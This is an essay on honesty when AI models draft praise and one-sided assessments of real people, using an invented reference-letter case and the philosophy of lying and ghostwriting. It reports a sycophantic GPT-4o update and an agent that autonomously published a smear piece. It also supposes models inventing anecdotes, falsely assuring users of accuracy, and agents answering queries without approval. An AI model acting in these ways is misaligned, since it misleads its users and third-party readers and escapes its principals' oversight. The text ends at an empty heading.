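# Honesty when AI models write praise and one-sided assessments of real people on request

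## The kinds of commissioned praise and the people they affect

Commissioned praise is favourable text about a real person, written because someone asked for it to be favourable. Reference letters, staff appraisals, award nominations, testimonials, press biographies, wedding toasts and eulogies can all take this form. Much of it is also one-sided, meaning that it presents only the considerations on one side of a question. However, a reference can praise a candidate warmly and still name a weakness. One-sided text can also contain no praise, as in a memo that collects only the grounds for dismissing someone.

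People have long had help with such texts, and in recent years much of it has come from language models such as those behind ChatGPT. EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) reported a study by the research organisation foundry10, in which roughly one in three students and teachers said they had used generative AI for college essays or recommendation letters. This figure combines students' essays with teachers' letters, so it only roughly indicates how common AI-drafted letters are. Riddhi Divanji, a co-author of the study, thought the share had most likely risen since the spring of 2024.

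JPMorgan Chase decided to let managers use AI to help write performance reviews, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025), and managers at other firms were already doing so with or without permission. In *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, Dellarocas (2026) observes that many managers use AI to polish what they write about employees. An executive at Passare, which makes funeral-home software, said its AI tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries, according to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025). OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which covers personal ChatGPT accounts, shows that in September 2026 writing came up more often in work messages than in other messages. That category includes all kinds of writing, and none of these sources separates out praise of a named person.

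Two medical teachers have described how they use AI to write recommendation letters from their own observations. Ronald Rodriguez, a urologist in San Antonio, types his observations of a student in whatever order they occur to him, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*. He gets an organised draft in about 30 seconds, asks for several revisions and edits the last one himself. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who teaches critical care at Emory University, writes the letter as rough bullet points and has the model turn them into paragraphs.

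In *Example*, a sample prompt from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM), the user uploads only a CV and a list of promotion criteria and asks for a letter with a section on each criterion. A CV is the subject's own account of their career, so the first draft contains none of the signatory's own observations. SAEM says the draft is a start that still needs refining and a more personal touch. If the signatory adds little at that stage, the letter mostly restates the CV instead of giving their own testimony.

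### The four parties

Every case involves four roles. The commissioner, usually the user, asks the model for the text. The signatory is the person in whose name it goes out. The subject is the person it is about, and the reader receives it and may base a decision on it. The model drafts the text, and philosophers disagree about whether a ghostwriter asserts anything by drafting.

According to Penn State's *Ethical Issues of Writing Recommendation Letters*, a manual for academics, a human letter-writer has obligations both to the student and to the people who will evaluate the letter. A model drafting the same letter normally interacts only with the person who requested it. The reader is not in the conversation to ask questions, and often the subject isn't there either.

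One person can hold several roles. A manager who asks for a letter and signs it is both commissioner and signatory. In a staff appraisal, the subject is also a reader, so inflated praise may mislead both her and the people who set her pay about her work.

A reference suffers most when the person who commissions it is also its subject, as in the old practice of applicants drafting their own letters. Fortune's *Why MBAs are writing their own recommendation letters* (2013) cites a survey by an association of admissions consultants, which found that recommenders had asked 38% of business-school applicants to write their own letters. Most consultants believed the true share was higher. Academics do this too. Penn State records that some faculty call the practice wholly unethical and others swear they have never heard of it, while a good number say that a department head once asked them to draft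 their own reference.

A self-drafted recommendation letter lacks a second person's judgment. Many applicants think of their recommenders as "corroborating witnesses" who confirm that the events in the application took place. The University of Michigan's *The Purpose of Letters of Recommendation* advises that a letter that only corroborates is unlikely to be effective. A self-drafted letter that the signatory barely reads doesn't even corroborate. A signatory can fix this by checking the claims and rewriting the text, and Penn State hopes that the applicant's draft amounts to a list of accomplishments for the proper author to use. A model has little way to tell these cases apart, since a request for "a recommendation letter for an analyst on my team" looks the same whether the manager or the analyst typed it.

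The roles are different in a eulogy. *ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes Tori McCun, who turned to ChatGPT for a eulogy after her father's sudden death, despite her three sisters' misgivings. McCun commissioned the eulogy and was also its signatory, since she delivered it. Her father, the subject, could no longer correct anything, and the people best placed to object were other family members.

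Some of the people affected hold none of the four roles. When a weak candidate gets a position because of an inflated letter, a better candidate misses out and never learns why. A medical-ethics article that Penn State quotes extends the letter-writer's duty to "future students, colleagues, researchers, and patients" who may encounter the applicant.

### Sorting the genres

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle classified speeches by whether their hearers are judges or observers. Judges have to decide something about the past or the future, while observers are the audience for ceremonial speeches of praise. His distinction suggests asking whether the reader of a piece of commissioned praise will rely on it to make a decision. It matters as much for honesty whether the reader knows that the text is partisan, meaning that the writer chose its contents to favour the subject. A reader who knows this can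 discount the praise or look for the other side, but one who does not will mistake the chosen facts for a full account.

| Genre | Does the reader decide something on the strength of it? | Does the reader know it is partisan? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference letter | Yes: a job, a place, a scholarship | Partly; readers expect support and also a truthful report |
| Appraisal | Yes: pay, promotion, sometimes dismissal | Usually not; the form promises an assessment |
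| Award nomination | Yes: who wins | Yes |
| Testimonial | Yes: whether to hire or buy | Partly; the seller's selection is plain, the drafting is not |
| Press biography | Seldom | Mostly, while its source is visible |
| Wedding toast | No | Yes |
| Eulogy | No | Yes |

Reference letters are the awkward case because they influence major decisions and their readers have incomplete knowledge. A former Stanford admissions director, in a talk that Penn State reproduces, recalled that when about 6% of applicants were admitted, officers told the committee what teachers had written, and those comments factored into the vote. Committees expect recommendations to be favorable, but vary in how much they discount the praise. When a Duke professor called a student "outstanding" in a letter to a British university, the search committee telephoned to ask whether someone had forged it.

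Appraisals are arguably more vulnerable to one-sided praise. A reader in the personnel department sees a form that is supposed to measure an employee against her duties, and has no reason to suspect that her manager asked a model to make it sound good. Someone nominating a person for an award argues openly for that person, and the judges read equally one-sided cases for the rivals. One-sidedness does less harm there, although a false statement still distorts the result.

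Toasts and eulogies draw a different sort of complaint, about whether the words and the feeling are authentically the speaker's. *Don't let AI give your eulogy* (Blashki, 2026) describes a speech at a colleague's retirement that was beautifully written, generously worded and "utterly lifeless". FlowingData's author would rather have a badly written, incomplete obituary from a loved one than a polished one from a machine. These objections would stand even if every compliment were accurate, so they bear only indirectly on whether the praise is honest about its subject.

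A text can also move from one row of the table to another. A retirement speech may end up in the file for an honorary degree, and a conference organiser may paste a press biography into a programme under the organiser's own name, where nobody can see that the subject supplied it. The two questions therefore apply more to how a text is used than to its genre, but a request for "a short bio" often tells the model only the genre.

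### How a language model produces a draft

A language model writes a letter one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a process that *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains for readers without technical training. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens, largely from the web, by having it predict each next token and adjusting it to reduce its errors. When a manager requests a letter about an employee, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the letter ends. The request influences every step, so the word "glowing" makes superlatives more likely. The model has no record of the employee unless the user pastes one in or connects a tool that can fetch it. When it lacks a fact, the most likely continuation may be something such letters usually contain, such as a junior colleague whom the employee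 mentored, whether or not that colleague exists.

After this first stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They show it sample requests with good answers, then apply preference training, which adjusts the model toward outputs that people, or models standing in for them, rate as better. In the common version that Barolo describes, raters compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' preferences. They then adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI describes its own training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its training signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and liked by users. In April 2025 the company updated its GPT-4o model and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to these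 signals. It found the updated model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift, and it began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. When a user requests a reference letter, this kind of feedback comes from the user who wanted the praise and not from the employer who receives the letter.

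That employer also can't learn much from the quality of the prose. The AAMC article describes a small study at West Virginia University in which ten faculty members rated letters for seven residency applicants, without knowing that AI had rewritten some of them, and overall rated the AI versions higher. In a Canadian study of 13 letters, three programme directors preferred the human originals to ChatGPT's alternatives. The samples are tiny, and the West Virginia team didn't define "quality", so the studies show at most that a model's draft can pass as a good letter, not that it is necessarily more accurate. Daniels Torrisi advises faculty to tell both students and institutions when AI has helped with the writing. Readers would then know who drafted the text, but not how the writer chose its contents.

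### The case of Dana

In an invented case, Lee manages Dana, an analyst who is applying for a job at another company, and asks a model for "a glowing letter". Dana ranks fourth among the team's twelve analysts. She finished 41 of her 50 projects on time and led a migration to a new system that cut the time needed to produce a report from three days to one. She received one written warning, for missing documentation, and has not repeated the lapse. The new job is in regulatory reporting, where documentation matters.

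Lee commissions and signs the reference letter, Dana is its subject, and the hiring manager at the other company reads it. The manager will use the letter to make a decision, and knows only in general that references tend to favor the candidate. Other applicants for the job also have a stake in the letter.

Dana is a good analyst, and a truthful writer can say plenty in her favor. The migration is the kind of specific achievement that readers value. Her rank of fourth out of twelve on the team supports "one of my stronger analysts" but not "the best analyst I have managed". Her 82% on-time rate could be impressive or mediocre, depending on how hard the projects were and how her colleagues did, and the record doesn't show which.

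It is hard to decide whether to mention the warning. Lee can reasonably think that a single lapse, since corrected, is a poor guide to Dana's future work, and that mentioning it would do disproportionate damage because readers of references tend to seize on even minor criticism. The hiring manager can also reasonably think that a documentation failure is the one item in the file that bears directly on this job.

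Much also depends on what Lee tells the model. If Lee pastes in the whole record, the model has the warning, and leaving it out of the letter is a choice. If Lee mentions only the migration and asks for a "glowing" letter, the model can't deliberately omit a warning it never received, but it has only one fact to fill a page and a strong incentive from its training to please. It could write a short letter, invent the rest, or ask Lee for more.

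A model can be honest or dishonest in the letter and, separately, in its conversation with Lee. It could write a favourable draft and tell Lee which claims the record does not support, or it could hand over the same draft without mentioning them. The central questions are therefore what the model may write about Dana and what it must tell Lee.

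## Whose statement a ghostwritten text is

Perhaps the model may write anything about Dana, because the letter is Lee's. Lee signs it, so Lee tells any falsehood it contains. Whether this is right depends partly on what lying is and what makes a sentence someone's own claim.

### Lying and asserting

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. If Lee writes to the hiring manager that Dana is the best analyst on the team, knowing that she ranks fourth and intending the manager to believe this claim, Lee is lying. If Lee has misread the ranking and thinks Dana came first, the same sentence is only a mistake. Not mentioning a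 written warning Dana received isn't a lie under this definition, since silence normally isn't a statement, but it may still mislead the manager.

Many philosophers deny that lying requires an intent to deceive. They point to a witness who gives false testimony under oath because he fears the defendant, and who seems to be lying even though he doesn't want anyone in court to believe him. Others loosen the condition that the speaker must believe the statement is false. Thomas Carson thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe it to be true, and Seana Shiffrin holds that someone who has no view on a claim, but asserts it without qualification, tells a lie. Their view matters for people who sign letters without checking them.

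Philosophers also disagree about whether a lie must be an assertion. An actor speaking a line on stage makes a statement, in the encyclopedia's broad sense of the word, but does not normally assert anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case, which takes more than uttering a meaningful sentence. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) give the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone and asserts nothing about Chad.

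Philosophers disagree about what more an assertion needs. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, sorts the theories into four families, which define assertions by the norms that govern them, their effects, their causes, or the commitments that come with them. Among philosophers who favour norms, some think you should assert only what is true, others only what you have warrant for, and others only what you know. On the commitment view, as Shapiro explains it in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (2018), to assert something is to commit yourself to its being true, under the norms of a social practice.

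The commitment view fits reference letters well. When Lee signs a letter with the sentence "Dana led the migration", the hiring manager may rely on it, and may hold Lee responsible if it turns out to be false. Under the knowledge rule, Lee should not assert that Dana mentored junior colleagues unless Lee knows she did. But these theories mostly assume that a sentence has one speaker, and a ghostwritten letter has at least two possible speakers.

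### Dividing up the speaker

In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) thought the ordinary idea of a speaker was too crude and called for finer distinctions. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for conversation researchers, summarises his three roles. The animator utters the words, the author selects them, and the principal is the person whose beliefs or sentiments they express. In ordinary talk one person fills all three roles.

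In Lee's case the model is the author of the letter, or at least of its first draft, and Lee is the principal. Because the letter is written, the animator does little more than send it. Tori McCun, who delivered a eulogy written with ChatGPT's help, was both animator and principal. When an applicant drafts their own reference and the boss signs it, the applicant is the author and the boss is supposed to be the principal.

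A hiring manager mainly wants to know what the principal thinks, but who wrote the text can matter too. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that when an expert human has generated a text, this is itself some evidence that the view in it is worth thinking about. He has emails and journal submissions in mind, but references may work similarly. A manager who spends an hour finding the right words for Dana shows that the manager thinks she is worth that time, which a thirty-second draft doesn't show. A reader who assumes that Lee wrote every word may therefore overestimate Lee's enthusiasm, even if every claim about Dana is true.

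Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* considers who answers for a falsehood told through a spokesperson, a question Goffman's roles don't settle. In proxy assertion, a principal asserts something through a proxy who speaks on their behalf. When Kevin Lewis read out a statement in 2017 denying that Barack Obama had ordered surveillance of any American citizen, Obama made the denial through him. This works only if the principal has authorised the proxy and the audience understands the arrangement. Ludwig also discusses a spokesman for Richard Nixon who may have believed that his announcement was false. In that case, Ludwig writes, the charge of lying falls on Nixon. The spokesman only has to believe that he is conveying what Nixon wants him to.

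Ludwig compares a spokesperson who can choose her own words to a ghostwriter. The person she speaks for intends the gist of what she says but not every detail, and can disavow the details he didn't intend. In 2017 Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and Ludwig observes that people didn't treat the Trump administration as committed to this claim.

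Lee has less room to disavow the letter. The hiring manager doesn't know that a model drafted it, so there is no understood arrangement of the sort Ludwig requires, but none is needed. Lee signs the letter, and Ludwig's account of ordinary assertion covers signing as well as speaking. After signing under "the best analyst I have managed", Lee can hardly tell the hiring manager that somebody else chose the words.

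### The argument that a ghostwriter cannot lie

These ideas support a permissive argument about what a model may draft:

1. Only someone who asserts something can lie in saying it.
2. The signatory asserts what is in the letter.
3. So the model does not lie by drafting it.
4. So honesty sets no limit on what the model drafts.

The argument would apply equally to human ghostwriters, and it is somewhat persuasive. We don't call a typist a liar for typing a dishonest letter, or a novelist for writing a liar's dialogue.

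The premise that only an asserter can lie is disputed. Under the widely accepted definition, an actor who delivers a line about his short life, hoping the audience will conclude that he is really dying, lies without asserting anything. Some writers count as lying any behaviour whose function is to give others false information, which might include writing a knowingly false draft. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that definitions this broad make lying the same as intentional deception, and most people want a word for something narrower. We can reasonably grant the premise for the sake of argument, but the more narrowly we define lying, the less we learn about someone's conduct from knowing that they did not lie.

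When Lee has read the draft, agreed with it and signed it, the letter is clearly Lee's assertion, so the model does not lie to the hiring manager. The model may also have made statements to Lee, though, and those could be lies.

The argument fails at its last step. If a man coaches his friend in a false alibi and the friend repeats it to the police, the coach hasn't lied to the police, because he has told them nothing. But he has helped to deceive them, and we rightly blame him for it.

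Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion about people who act for others. In his example, an owner sells a property through an estate agent, and both know it is defective. The owner is the author of the sale as long as the agent stays within the authority the owner gave, and the owner normally owes any compensation. But both are to blame, because each took part intentionally. He also argues that nobody can authorise a wrongful act, because people can only hand over powers they have. If Lee has no right to deceive the hiring manager, Lee can't give a ghostwriter that right.

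This conflicts with Ludwig's view that Nixon, not his spokesman, is responsible for knowingly spreading the falsehood. His view is plausible as an account of who lied, but much less so as an account of who did wrong, at least when the spokesman knows the truth and could refuse to speak. A spokesman might reply that everyone knows he is only passing on a message. That is some defence at a press conference, where listeners can see that he speaks for someone else, but a hidden ghostwriter can't use it.

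A defender of the permissive argument could accept all this and say that helping to deceive is a different kind of wrong, so *honesty* still sets no limit on the draft. This is partly a dispute about words, because on either description there are things the model should not write for Lee. But the kind of wrong affects where the limit falls. If drafting a sentence were the same as asserting it, a model would do wrong whenever it drafted a sentence it believed was false. Whether the text is likely to deceive anyone matters if the wrong is complicity in deception. A personnel trainer, for example, might ask for an absurdly inflated reference so that trainees can practise spotting inflation. The model can write that reference, even if it contains the same sentences the model should refuse to write for Lee.

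What the model has reason to think also matters. Garcia-Godinez allows a proxy an excuse for ignorance that is not the proxy's fault. The model has that kind of excuse if Lee tells it that Dana ranked first and nothing in the conversation suggests otherwise, but not if Lee has pasted in the record showing that she ranked fourth.

The size of the model's contribution could also matter. Lee can think of the phrase "best analyst" without help. A detailed story about how Dana calmed an angry client at midnight is harder to make up and would do more to convince a reader, so a model that supplies such a story on request contributes more to the deception than one that supplies a superlative.

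### What the model tells Lee

A model's reply often contains more than the draft. It may open with a remark about the letter or end with an offer to change it, and Lee may ask questions about it afterwards. Ludwig notices a similar mixture at press conferences, where a spokesperson who greets reporters by name or makes a joke speaks for herself and is responsible for what she says.

When the model tells Lee "This is accurate," it makes a statement of this kind, and Lee may sign the letter because of it. Lee is the audience for that statement, not the principal, so the permissive argument doesn't excuse the model if the statement is false. Suppose the draft calls Dana the best analyst on the team, and the model has the full record, which shows that she isn't. If Lee knows this and signs anyway, Lee tells the lie and the model has helped. But if the model also tells Lee that everything in the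 letter matches the record, that second falsehood is the model's own.

A model also usually can't support a claim that the draft is "accurate". It can compare the draft with the record Lee supplied, but it normally can't find out whether that record is right. It may be able to support the statement "Each claim matches the record you gave me."

Ludwig shows how speakers exploit uncertainty about whose voice they are using. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, then a spokesperson for Donald Trump, told a television interviewer that she did not find Obama's denial credible, but that she could not speak for Trump on whether he believed it. Viewers could take her opinion as the administration's, and the administration could later disown it. A model's reply can be unintentionally ambiguous in a similar way. If it begins "Here is an accurate, glowing letter for Dana", Lee may take "accurate" as an assurance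 or as a repetition of the request. Keeping the draft separate from comments on it makes this confusion less likely.

An invented detail causes a different problem. Suppose Lee mentions only the migration, and the model's draft adds that Dana mentored two junior colleagues through it. Lee manages twelve analysts and was not at every meeting, so Lee might sign, thinking that this sounds like Dana or that the model found it in an attached file. Lee believes the sentence and so does not lie. By the permissive argument, the model doesn't lie to the hiring manager either. But the invented detail still gives a false belief to Lee and then to the hiring manager.

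The permissive argument depends on the signatory to keep the letter honest, but Lee can't withhold a falsehood that Lee hasn't noticed. An unnoticed falsehood is worse than an exaggeration Lee chose, at least in terms of what the model owes Lee, because the model has put Lee's name to a claim that Lee might have refused to make.

Lee asked for a letter about a real employee, so by handing over a finished draft, the model gives Lee the impression that the facts in it have a source. It implies to Lee that Dana mentored someone, although the draft is addressed to the hiring manager and the model never tells Lee this directly. The same sentence would not give that impression if Lee had asked for a template with made-up examples, or if the model added a short note beside the draft saying that the mentoring is invented. With the note, Lee could confirm the detail, replace it or cut it.

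### A speech, an unread letter and an agent

Pro Rhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?* quotes the media blogger Dan Kennedy, who complained about newspaper articles published under the names of four US Senate candidates. Kennedy admitted that he holds written words to a higher standard than spoken ones. He said people know that politicians have speechwriters, and a candidate at least has to say the words of a speech, while a ghostwritten article "might never even be seen by the candidate".

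A speech therefore suits the permissive argument quite well, because the speaker utters every sentence and the audience roughly understands how speeches come about. It is hard to deny that the speaker asserts what the speech contains, or at least the parts the audience is meant to take as fact. But a speaker can say a sentence without having checked it. Someone giving a speech at a colleague's retirement could sincerely read out an invented anecdote and learn from the colleague's reaction that it never happened.

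Suppose Lee sends Dana's letter without reading it. Whether Lee has asserted that Dana mentored two colleagues depends on what makes someone the speaker. If a speaker must intend to communicate that particular claim, Lee did not assert it, because Lee intended only to recommend Dana. *Group Speakers* uses statements by groups to argue against this sort of view, and proposes that someone is a speaker because they have certain responsibilities. That proposal fits Lee's position better, because the hiring manager will treat the letter as Lee's whether or not Lee read it, and Lee knew this when sending it. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, similarly argues that people who join an organisation can accept its structure without fully knowing it, just as one can accept a contract without reading the fine print.

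If Lee asserts the letter without reading it, Lee does not lie under the widely accepted definition, because Lee doesn't believe that anything in it is false. The letter could then contain five falsehoods without anyone having lied. On Shiffrin's view Lee does lie, by asserting without qualification things on which Lee has no opinion. Her account seems better for reference letters, because a person who signs one vouches for its contents, and Lee has vouched for sentences Lee has never seen. If Lee doesn't read the letter, nobody will catch the model's mistakes. A message from Lee such as "I have forty of these to send tonight, just give me something" gives the model a strong hint that Lee won't read it.

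An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and take actions by itself, could send the letter as well as write it. Suppose Lee gives an agent access to an email account and tells it to deal with Dana's reference, and it writes the letter and sends it from Lee's address. The agent is now both author and animator, and Lee is the principal only for the general message that Dana is good. The hiring manager sees Lee's name and assumes that Lee has approved the text.

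Under Ludwig's account, Lee could disavow details that go beyond the agent's instructions, but if Lee learns of them and says nothing, people may fairly take the silence as endorsement. According to Garcia-Godinez, a proxy that oversteps its authority becomes the author of the act and owes any compensation, but a program has no money to pay it. He allows that a principal who failed to supervise the proxy may also be liable, which seems to apply to Lee.

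The hiring manager might write back to ask whether Dana has ever received a warning, and the agent, which has her file, might answer that she has not. This is no longer ghostwriting, because Lee has neither seen the question nor approved the answer. Williams and Bayne report a distinction between a proxy who reads from a script and only passes on the principal's assertion, and one who is free to interpret the principal and makes assertions about what the principal believes. An agent that answers new questions acts as the second kind of proxy, so its "no" is an assertion if it can assert anything at all.

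Sometimes there may be no one who commissioned the text either. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) describes an AI agent that submitted code to an open-source software project in February 2026. After a developer blocked the submission, the agent published a personalised smear piece about him, acting autonomously according to HIIG. An agent could publish a flattering profile in the same way, and the permissive argument wouldn't apply because it requires a signatory.

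### Whether a model can believe what it writes

The argument so far assumes that the model can know, believe and assert things. Many philosophers doubt this. Williams and Bayne collect four objections to the idea that chatbots assert: chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to think about other minds, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

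Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, press the last objection. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. Some models may meet the first requirement after suitable training, but they think no model meets the second, because losing credibility isn't bad for a model in the way it is for a person. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaints button. It responds to criticism, but we would not say that anyone had punished it or that it had been making assertions.

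In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, and that this care is a form of respect that calls for respect in return. He holds that we don't owe language models this respect, and infers that they are not cooperative partners in conversation. In *beyond bullshit*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz discuss the popular view that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements whose speaker doesn't care whether they are true.

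Some experiments count against the claim of complete indifference. Williams and Bayne describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This suggests that a model can have something that works partly like a belief, but it doesn't show that a model drafting a reference registers "Dana is the best analyst" as false.

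Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only partly. Marsili similarly argues that a model's utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. If they are right, there may be no clear answer to whether a model that says "this is accurate" about a false draft has lied to Lee.

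But suppose models have no beliefs at all. Then a model can't lie to the hiring manager or to Lee. It also can't be an accomplice in the ordinary sense, because an accomplice has to know, or at least have reason to know, what is going on. This doesn't fully vindicate the permissive side, because it clears only the model. The hiring manager still relies on a false letter, and Lee may still have signed made-up claims in good faith.

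Löhr points out in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a person who makes a false assertion owes the hearer an apology or an excuse. When a chatbot produces the falsehood, perhaps nobody can appropriately be held to that obligation. He doesn't think treating the chatbot as its owner's proxy solves the problem. This responsibility gap is fairly small in the letter itself, because Lee signed it. It is larger in the conversation beforehand, where Lee is the person misled and no human gave the assurance.

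The law may have a way to deal with such cases. *The Phantom Agent* argues that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner states, and that courts can attribute the conduct of AI systems to identifiable human principals. For a false assurance to Lee, the developer is one plausible principal, because it trained the model and could have trained it to behave differently.

Part of the case against the permissive argument therefore holds even if models believe nothing. Anyone can check whether a draft contradicts the record that Lee supplied, whether it adds details that aren't in that record, and whether the model told Lee about them. Developers can train models to meet these requirements without settling what a model believes. The standard becomes "this conflicts with the information the model has" instead of "the model believes this is false". Under that standard, the model couldn't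 rank Dana first, and it would have to tell Lee that it had invented the mentoring. But every sentence of a letter could pass the check and the letter could still give the hiring manager a badly wrong idea of how Dana works.

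## False, misleading and one-sided praise

A writer can mislead a hiring manager in several ways, and only some of them require a false sentence. It helps to separate six things that a writer may do when praising someone:

- A false factual claim is a checkable statement that is not true.
- An invented detail is a specific statement for which the writer has no source.
- An exaggerated evaluation is a judgment of someone's merit that is stronger than the writer's evidence or private opinion supports.
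- A false implicature is something untrue that the writer conveys without stating it.
- A material omission is leaving out a fact that would change the reader's decision.
- A fair selection of strengths is a choice of true, favourable facts that doesn't lead the reader to a false belief about anything important to the decision.

These can overlap. The model had no basis for writing that Dana mentored two junior colleagues, so the sentence is invented even if it happens to be true. If she never mentored anyone, it is also false. Only fair selection is clearly honest in a reference letter.

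### What readers infer from silence

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) introduced the word "implicature" for what speakers convey beyond what they say. Grice assumes that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. Under his maxims, speakers should give as much information as that purpose requires, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for, and be relevant and clear. A knowingly false claim breaks the maxim against falsehood, an invented detail breaks the one about evidence, and omitting an important fact usually breaks the one about giving enough information.

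One of Grice's examples is a reference letter. A teacher is writing about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and the whole letter consists of praise for the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader can reason as follows:

1. The teacher isn't refusing to cooperate, because then he would not have written at all.
2. He isn't short of information, because the candidate is his own pupil.
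3. He knows that the reader wants to hear more than this.
4. So he must want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
5. That makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Everything in the letter is favourable, but it leaves the reader with a low opinion of the candidate. The reader infers this from the teacher's silence about philosophy, because he expects the teacher to discuss it and believes that he could. He would infer nothing from the teacher's silence about the candidate's cooking.

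Grice's teacher conveys what he really thinks, but the same technique can deceive. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, imagines an established professor who wants to push a brilliant student out of academia and sends a letter about her that mentions only her English and her attendance. The professor writes nothing false but falsely implies that she is a weak student.

An AI-drafted letter could imply criticism by accident. Suppose Lee is in a hurry and tells the model only that Dana is punctual and pleasant, and the model is careful to add nothing. The hiring manager assumes that Lee wrote the letter and knows Dana's work, so she may conclude that Dana's analysis is poor. A short, accurate letter can therefore be unfair to its subject, and the model would do better to ask Lee for more facts than to pad the letter or leave it thin.

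Grice also distinguishes between flouting a maxim and quietly violating it. The teacher in his example flouts the maxim about giving enough information by leaving out so much that the reader is bound to notice. If Lee leaves out Dana's written warning, hoping that the hiring manager won't notice, Lee quietly violates the maxim, which Grice says is liable to mislead. A third option is to opt out openly, as people do when they say that their lips are sealed. Lee could write that the letter covers only Dana's technical work, which would cancel any suggestion that it is a full account.

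If the hiring manager expects a referee to mention a warning, she will take Lee's silence to mean that Dana never had one, and Lee will have conveyed a falsehood. If she assumes that referees list only strengths, she will infer nothing from the silence. Leaving out the warning may still be a material omission, since she lacks a fact that could have changed her mind.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

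Many people feel that it is more respectable to mislead with the truth than to lie. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, illustrates the difference with someone who pretends to be an expert on statistics. She is lying if she says "I'm an expert on statistics", but deliberately misleading if she truthfully mentions having appeared on a United Nations panel about statistics to give that impression. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that misleading is no better than lying if everything else is equal. She thinks a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie, except in a few special contexts such as testimony under oath.

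In Barber's reconstruction of Saul's argument, lying could be worse than misleading only because of its outcome, motive or method. But the outcome and motive can be the same. Lee can want the hiring manager to believe that Dana has a clean record, and can achieve this with either a false sentence or a carefully chosen true one. Only the method then differs, and Barber agrees with Saul that this particular difference is trivial, like the difference between using a gun and a dagger.

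A common reply is that people who are misled share the responsibility, because they drew the false conclusion themselves. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review of Saul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes her answer that a mugger is no less to blame if the victim was wandering through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in plain view. The reviewer objects that a mugging victim needn't do anything to be mugged, whereas a misled person has to form the false belief. This difference is real, but I doubt it helps Lee much, because people reading a reference normally draw conclusions from what the referee chose to mention.

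Other philosophers defend the traditional view that lying is worse than misleading. In *Liar!*, Webber (2013) argues that we have good reason to condemn lying more strongly because it damages credibility differently. Once we catch someone lying, we can't trust what they state or what they suggest, but we may still trust the plain statements of someone who has only misled us. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler argues that words keep their meanings because speakers follow a convention of truthfulness, and that liars treat other speakers unfairly by breaking it, while misleaders do not. Viebahn replies that some lies are not unfair in this way, and that fairness isn't the only morally relevant difference.

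Rees thinks that misleading is generally worse than lying. According to the Diversity Reading List's abstract of *Better Lie*, a misleader exploits a greater trust than a liar because he relies on us to work out what he meant as well as to accept what he asserts. This seems a good description of what happens to a reader who is misled because she read a reference closely and in good faith.

Webber is right that a plain statement is useful to the reader in a way that a hint is not. If Lee writes that Dana has never had a warning, the hiring manager can later prove Lee wrong. If Lee only hints at it, Lee can deny having meant it. But this deniability mostly makes the deception harder to prove. Barber compares two shoplifters, one who disables the security tags and one who drops things into his bag and claims it was a mistake if anyone stops him. The second is just as much a thief, even though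 he has a better excuse.

Barber would draw the moral line elsewhere. He calls it dishonest to *express* something one knows to be untrue, whether by stating it or by insinuating it. Someone who scatters a neighbour's rubbish at night to make the neighbour think there are foxes about deceives him without expressing anything. On this view, a false hint in Dana's letter is dishonest in the same way as a lie. Silence about the warning may be more like scattering the rubbish, if Lee merely hopes the subject won't come up. It could still be wrong, because it deceives someone who is relying on Lee.

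### Experiments on misleading with the truth

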